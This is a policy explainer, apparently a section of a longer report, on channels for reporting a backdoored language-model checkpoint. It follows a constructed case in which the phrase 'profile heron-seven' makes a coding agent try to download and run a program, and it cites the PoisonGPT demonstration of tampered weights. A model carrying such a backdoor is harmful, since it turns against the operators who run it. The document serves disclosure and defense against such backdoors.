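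To check a model, the user would compute the file's hash and compare it with a downloaded list. This works for exact copies but not for fine-tuned, merged or compressed versions, so the list should also name known versions derived from the affected checkpoint. Once the service considers the trigger safe to publish, the list could also come with a test that runs the trigger in a sandbox. A user who never downloads the list would get no warning and would depend on whatever limits the agent already has.

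## Where reports of a backdoored model can be sent today

No central service for reporting suspected triggers exists yet, so the logistics company in the constructed case has to use channels designed for other problems. The table lists the main ones as of late 2026 and shows whether each would probably accept a report about the company's poisoned checkpoint, which tried to download and run a program after reading "profile heron-seven".

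| Channel | Who can report | Would the case fit? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act (product security) | Manufacturers must, others may | Probably, if the checkpoint is part of a product that customers run themselves |
| EU AI Act (serious incidents) | Providers of high-risk systems and of the most capable general-purpose models | No, because the sandbox prevented any harm |
| California's SB 53 (frontier models) | Developers must, the public may | No, because nobody was hurt |
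| MITRE's AI Incident Sharing | Any organization | Yes |
| CVE (numbered software vulnerabilities) | Anyone | Possibly |
| The hub that hosts the model | Any user | Yes |

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) sets security rules for hardware and software sold in the EU. Most of the rules take effect on December 11, 2027, but the reporting duties began on September 11, 2026, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). The software-security group SAFECode says the reporting duties also apply to products that were already on the market.

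McCann FitzGerald's *Cyber Resilience Act* defines the two kinds of event that manufacturers have to report. One is an actively exploited vulnerability, meaning there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it. The other is a severe incident, which includes any incident that has led, or could lead, to malicious code running in the product or on the user's systems.

The manufacturer has to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of an exploited vulnerability or severe incident, and a full notification within 72 hours, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. The final report is due within a month for a severe incident, or 14 days after a fix becomes available for an exploited vulnerability. The manufacturer files each report once, on a single platform. The report goes to the national computer security incident response team (CSIRT) in the country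 where the manufacturer has its main establishment, and normally to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, at the same time. That CSIRT then informs its counterparts in the other countries where the product is available.

Whether the Cyber Resilience Act covers a model depends partly on where it runs. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, the Commission's July 2026 guidance says that the act covers software that users obtain and run on their own systems, but not software they only access remotely. The act would cover a coding agent that the logistics company runs on its own computers, but usually not a chatbot on a provider's website. It also covers remote processing that a product needs to work, if the manufacturer is responsible for that processing, so an installed app that depends on its maker's hosted model could be covered too.

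A supplier who publishes only a weights file could argue that it isn't software, because the act defines software as computer code and weights are numbers. If the supplier instead sells a coding agent with the checkpoint inside, the agent is the product and the checkpoint is one of its components. The act also largely exempts free and open-source software that its publisher doesn't make money from, which would describe many models on public hubs. The Product Compliance Institute's *Draft Commission guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that the Commission may later issue guidance on how the CRA and the AI Act interact.

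If the supplier does sell the agent as a product, the poisoned checkpoint probably qualifies as a severe incident, because the definition includes malicious code that could have run, and only the customer's sandbox stopped it. It may also be an actively exploited vulnerability if someone put the phrase in the configuration file on purpose. A trigger that a scanner recovered from an unused model would not count as one, because nobody had exploited it. According to TechTarget, manufacturers do not have to report routine bugs or flaws that they patch before anyone exploits them.

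The supplier could meet the short deadlines with an incomplete first report. According to guidance quoted by TechTarget, the Commission expects manufacturers to update their notifications as their investigations advance. The supplier could send the checkpoint's hash and a description of the behavior on the first day, then add the trigger after reproducing it. Tracing the poisoned training examples could wait for the final report.

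These duties fall on the supplier, not on the logistics company. But the act also provides for voluntary reports and requires manufacturers to notify users, according to *Reporting obligations* by the compliance vendor Sorena. The notification duty makes the CRA unusually useful for backdoors, because operators need to know if their copy is affected. The act does not require the CSIRT to run the model, confirm the trigger or look for it in related checkpoints.

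### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act is the only one of these laws that names the attack. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have, where appropriate, measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" data poisoning and model poisoning. The European Commission's *Article 15* page defines model poisoning as an attack on pre-trained components used in training, which fits a backdoored base model. But the article covers how providers design their systems and does not create a place to send reports.

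It also doesn't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems until December 2, 2027 for systems in listed areas such as employment, education and law enforcement, and until August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Under the same amendment, a high-risk system that meets the CRA's security requirements can count as meeting those in Article 15. A coding agent at a logistics company would probably not be high-risk in any case.

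Providers of high-risk systems have up to 15 days to report a serious incident to the national market surveillance authority, according to the European Commission's *Article 73* page. The limit is ten days if someone has died and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Some providers, including companies whose system is built on their own general-purpose model, report to the Commission's AI Office instead.

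A serious incident has to involve actual harm. The definition in SpringLex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. A backdoor in a model that controls a power grid would qualify if it had shut down the grid, but not if its trigger had been confirmed before anyone used it. The definition therefore excludes the most useful alerts, which arrive before the attacker succeeds.

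Under Article 73, a provider must tell the authorities before it carries out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule would suit a backdoor investigation well because retraining a suspicious model could destroy the evidence. The provider would have to keep the original checkpoint intact.

It is unclear whether anyone has to file these reports yet. The AI Act became generally applicable on August 2, 2026, and the amendment did not postpone Article 73. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not start until December 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that the Commission had not published its final guidance on Article 73 by late July 2026. By then, only a few countries, including Ireland and Italy, had notified the Commission of their contact points.

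The duties for the most capable general-purpose models, those with systemic risk, are already in force. Article 55 requires their providers to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. A voluntary code of practice adds details, including a five-day limit for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach, according to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Such a breach could well include an outsider tampering with a model's weights.

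The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists what the reports must contain, including the chain of events, the model's involvement and an analysis of the root cause. A company that signs the code must also give users, downstream developers and third parties a clear way to report incidents to it. If the supplier's base model came from such a company, the logistics company could use that route. The supplier probably has no such duty, because a model fine-tuned for one industry would rarely reach the systemic-risk threshold.

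### California's SB 53

California's law on frontier models, SB 53, comes close to describing a backdoor. Its definition of a "critical safety incident" includes unauthorized modification of a frontier model's weights, but only if this results in death or bodily injury. The definition also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that injures or kills someone, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A blocked download meets none of these criteria. The law also applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which excludes most models on public hubs.

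California's Office of Emergency Services must set up a way for both developers and members of the public to file reports, according to the bill summary in Sidley's *Cal SB53 Artificial Intelligence Models Large Developers*. But people who file reports may learn little in return. CalMatters (2025) reports that nobody can obtain the reports through public-records requests, and that even the versions for the legislature and the governor may have parts redacted. The office's first annual report on the incidents it has reviewed is due on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The law requires that report to be anonymized and aggregated, so operators won't learn from it which checkpoint to stop using.

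### Voluntary sharing in the US

The research organization MITRE launched AI Incident Sharing in October 2024. Organizations can submit incidents involving AI systems even if no one was harmed, and MITRE shares anonymized versions with trusted contributors. MITRE also maintains ATLAS, a catalog of attacks on AI that includes poisoned training data and manipulated models, so the logistics company would find suitable terms there for its report.

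Anonymizing reports encourages companies to send them, but it makes the reports less useful to others. If MITRE removed the supplier's name and the checkpoint's hash to protect the sender, other operators could learn about the technique but couldn't check whether they run the same file.

The US cybersecurity agency CISA published a playbook in January 2025 on how AI providers, developers and adopters can voluntarily share information about incidents. In July 2025, the White House called for an AI information sharing and analysis center (AI-ISAC). Companies use ISACs to exchange information about threats, usually within one industry. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the White House plan gave the job of setting up the center to the Department of Homeland Security, the Commerce Department's AI standards center and the White House's cybersecurity office.

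Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reported that by February 2026 the center was still the subject of an "ongoing policy dialogue", in the words of CISA official Nick Andersen, who knew of no completion date. IT-ISAC, the information-technology industry's own center, argued in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* that companies should use existing centers. These already have members and procedures, but a poisoned checkpoint can spread through many industries at once. A logistics company, a hospital and a bank that all use it might report to three different centers, each of which would see only one odd case.

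### Can a flaw in the weights get a CVE number?

CVE is the international system that gives each publicly known software vulnerability its own number, such as CVE-2024-3094. Security tools use these numbers to check whether a company runs affected software. Authorized organizations, often the software's makers, assign the numbers.

The CVE Program defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. This definition does not exclude model weights, and existing CVE entries resemble a backdoor in the checkpoint of a well-known coding agent in two ways. CVE-2024-3094 is a backdoor that someone deliberately planted in two versions of xz, a compression tool used in many Linux systems. CVE-2025-32711 is a prompt-injection flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, where the danger came from how a language model responded to text.

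The case for a CVE number is weaker if the supplier built the checkpoint to attack users, because CVE numbers mostly cover flaws in legitimate products. Packages published only to attack users usually go into separate databases, such as the Open Source Security Foundation's Malicious Packages list. At first, the logistics company wouldn't know whether the supplier had intended the attack.

A CVE number is also less useful for a model than for ordinary software. The CVE entry for the xz backdoor lists versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, and users can install another version. Models often have no version numbers, so an entry would need the checkpoint's hash and a list of known models derived from it. Switching to a different model might be the only reliable fix.

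In *On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems* (2020), Spring and colleagues ran a thought experiment on what would happen if flaws in machine-learning algorithms and trained models received CVE numbers. They concluded that the numbers could help connect academics, who knew about such flaws, with the people who run the systems. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which helps researchers and companies handle vulnerabilities, had already issued a note on adversarial examples that year. The note covered classifiers trained by gradient descent in general, so it could not help anyone look for a particular model file.

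### What model hubs do

A report about a downloaded model can go most directly to the hub that hosts it. Hugging Face has worked with the security company Protect AI since October 2024 to scan uploaded models, in addition to running its antivirus and pickle checks. By April 2025, Protect AI had scanned more than four million model versions and flagged about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. These scans look mainly for dangerous code and suspicious file structures, so a model with a backdoor in its weights can pass all of them.

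Users can report a model on Hugging Face from the model's page or by writing to the platform's security staff. The platform can act quickly when the evidence is clear. After ReversingLabs found two malicious models there in early 2025, Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours of the firm's report.

The closest precedent for tampered weights is *PoisonGPT*, a 2023 demonstration by the company Mithril Security. Mithril edited an open language model to give a false answer about the first person on the moon but otherwise behave normally, then uploaded it under a name one letter different from the original developer's. Hugging Face later disabled the model. That decision was easy because Mithril had announced what it had done and the account name was misleading. A report about "profile heron-seven" would require the platform's staff to run the model and judge whether its behavior was a planted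 backdoor, a natural trojan or an ordinary error.

Removing a model stops new downloads but doesn't affect existing copies. Anyone can download a public model without an account, so the platform has no complete list of people to warn. Gated models are an exception because users must share their username and email address with the publisher before downloading, but this helps only if the publisher is honest.

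Hugging Face could still reach some of the people affected. Uploaders can declare which base model theirs came from, and the platform displays these relationships on the model's page. It could use them to contact the owners of derived models, but it would miss copies whose uploaders declared nothing. A notice on the disabled page, with the file's hash and the reason for removal, would also help operators who check back.

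### Standard flaw reports and a coordination center

Longpre, Klyman and colleagues proposed a system designed for AI in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (March 2025). They argued that reporting practices for general-purpose AI lag far behind those in software security, and recommended three changes:

1. Researchers should use a standard flaw report and follow agreed rules when testing systems. The report identifies the system and its version, describes the flaw and gives the information needed to reproduce and prioritize it.
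2. AI companies should run disclosure programs that accept many kinds of flaw, not only conventional security bugs. They should also promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules.
3. A coordination center should pass each report on to everyone it may concern, because a flaw in one system often affects others.

The poisoned checkpoint would fit this system better than it fits any of the laws. The system's definition of a flaw does not require harm to have occurred, and its standard report could hold most of an alert's contents, with added fields for file hashes and the suspected trigger. The coordination center matters most because it could send one report to the supplier, the base model's developer, the hub and other operators, which no existing channel does.

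Companies may worry that a report will be used against them in court or by a regulator. For general-purpose models, the Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal notes. In the US, the legal position has become less certain. The Department of Homeland Security's new council for sharing threat information lacks the liability protections of its predecessor, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. A 2015 law protects companies that share threat information, but Congress has kept it in force through short extensions. In February, the think tank FDD (2026) reported that the latest extension, in the House's spending package, ran only through September 30, 2026, and called for a long-term renewal.

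The legal protection that Longpre and colleagues propose addresses a different risk, that a company will sue the researcher who reports the flaw. This protection matters most for hosted models, whose terms of service may forbid testing for backdoors. Someone who tests downloaded weights on an isolated computer needs the company's permission less often, but could still face a defamation claim for wrongly calling a supplier's model backdoored.

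Workload is a more practical objection. Scanners produce many false positives, and language models make it easy to write convincing reports about flaws that don't exist. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, ended their bug bounty in January 2026 after receiving many worthless AI-written submissions. A standard form doesn't prevent this and may make such reports easier to produce. But a center could rerun each reported input automatically before anyone reads the report.

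Deciding what to keep secret is harder, because a published trigger reaches attackers as well as operators. To address this, the CRA lets a CSIRT delay passing a notification to other countries in exceptional circumstances, and the Commission adopted detailed rules on those circumstances in December 2025. California's approach is less suitable for backdoors because it can withhold even the name of the affected model. Releasing the details in stages, as described earlier, would avoid most of the problem.

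Parts of the proposal have since appeared elsewhere, though not necessarily because of it. The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, requires signatories to accept reports from third parties, and SB 53 lets the public report to the state. In January 2026, the bug-bounty company HackerOne published standard terms that companies can adopt to protect good-faith AI research. None of these measures creates a center to test a suspected trigger and warn everyone who runs the checkpoint.
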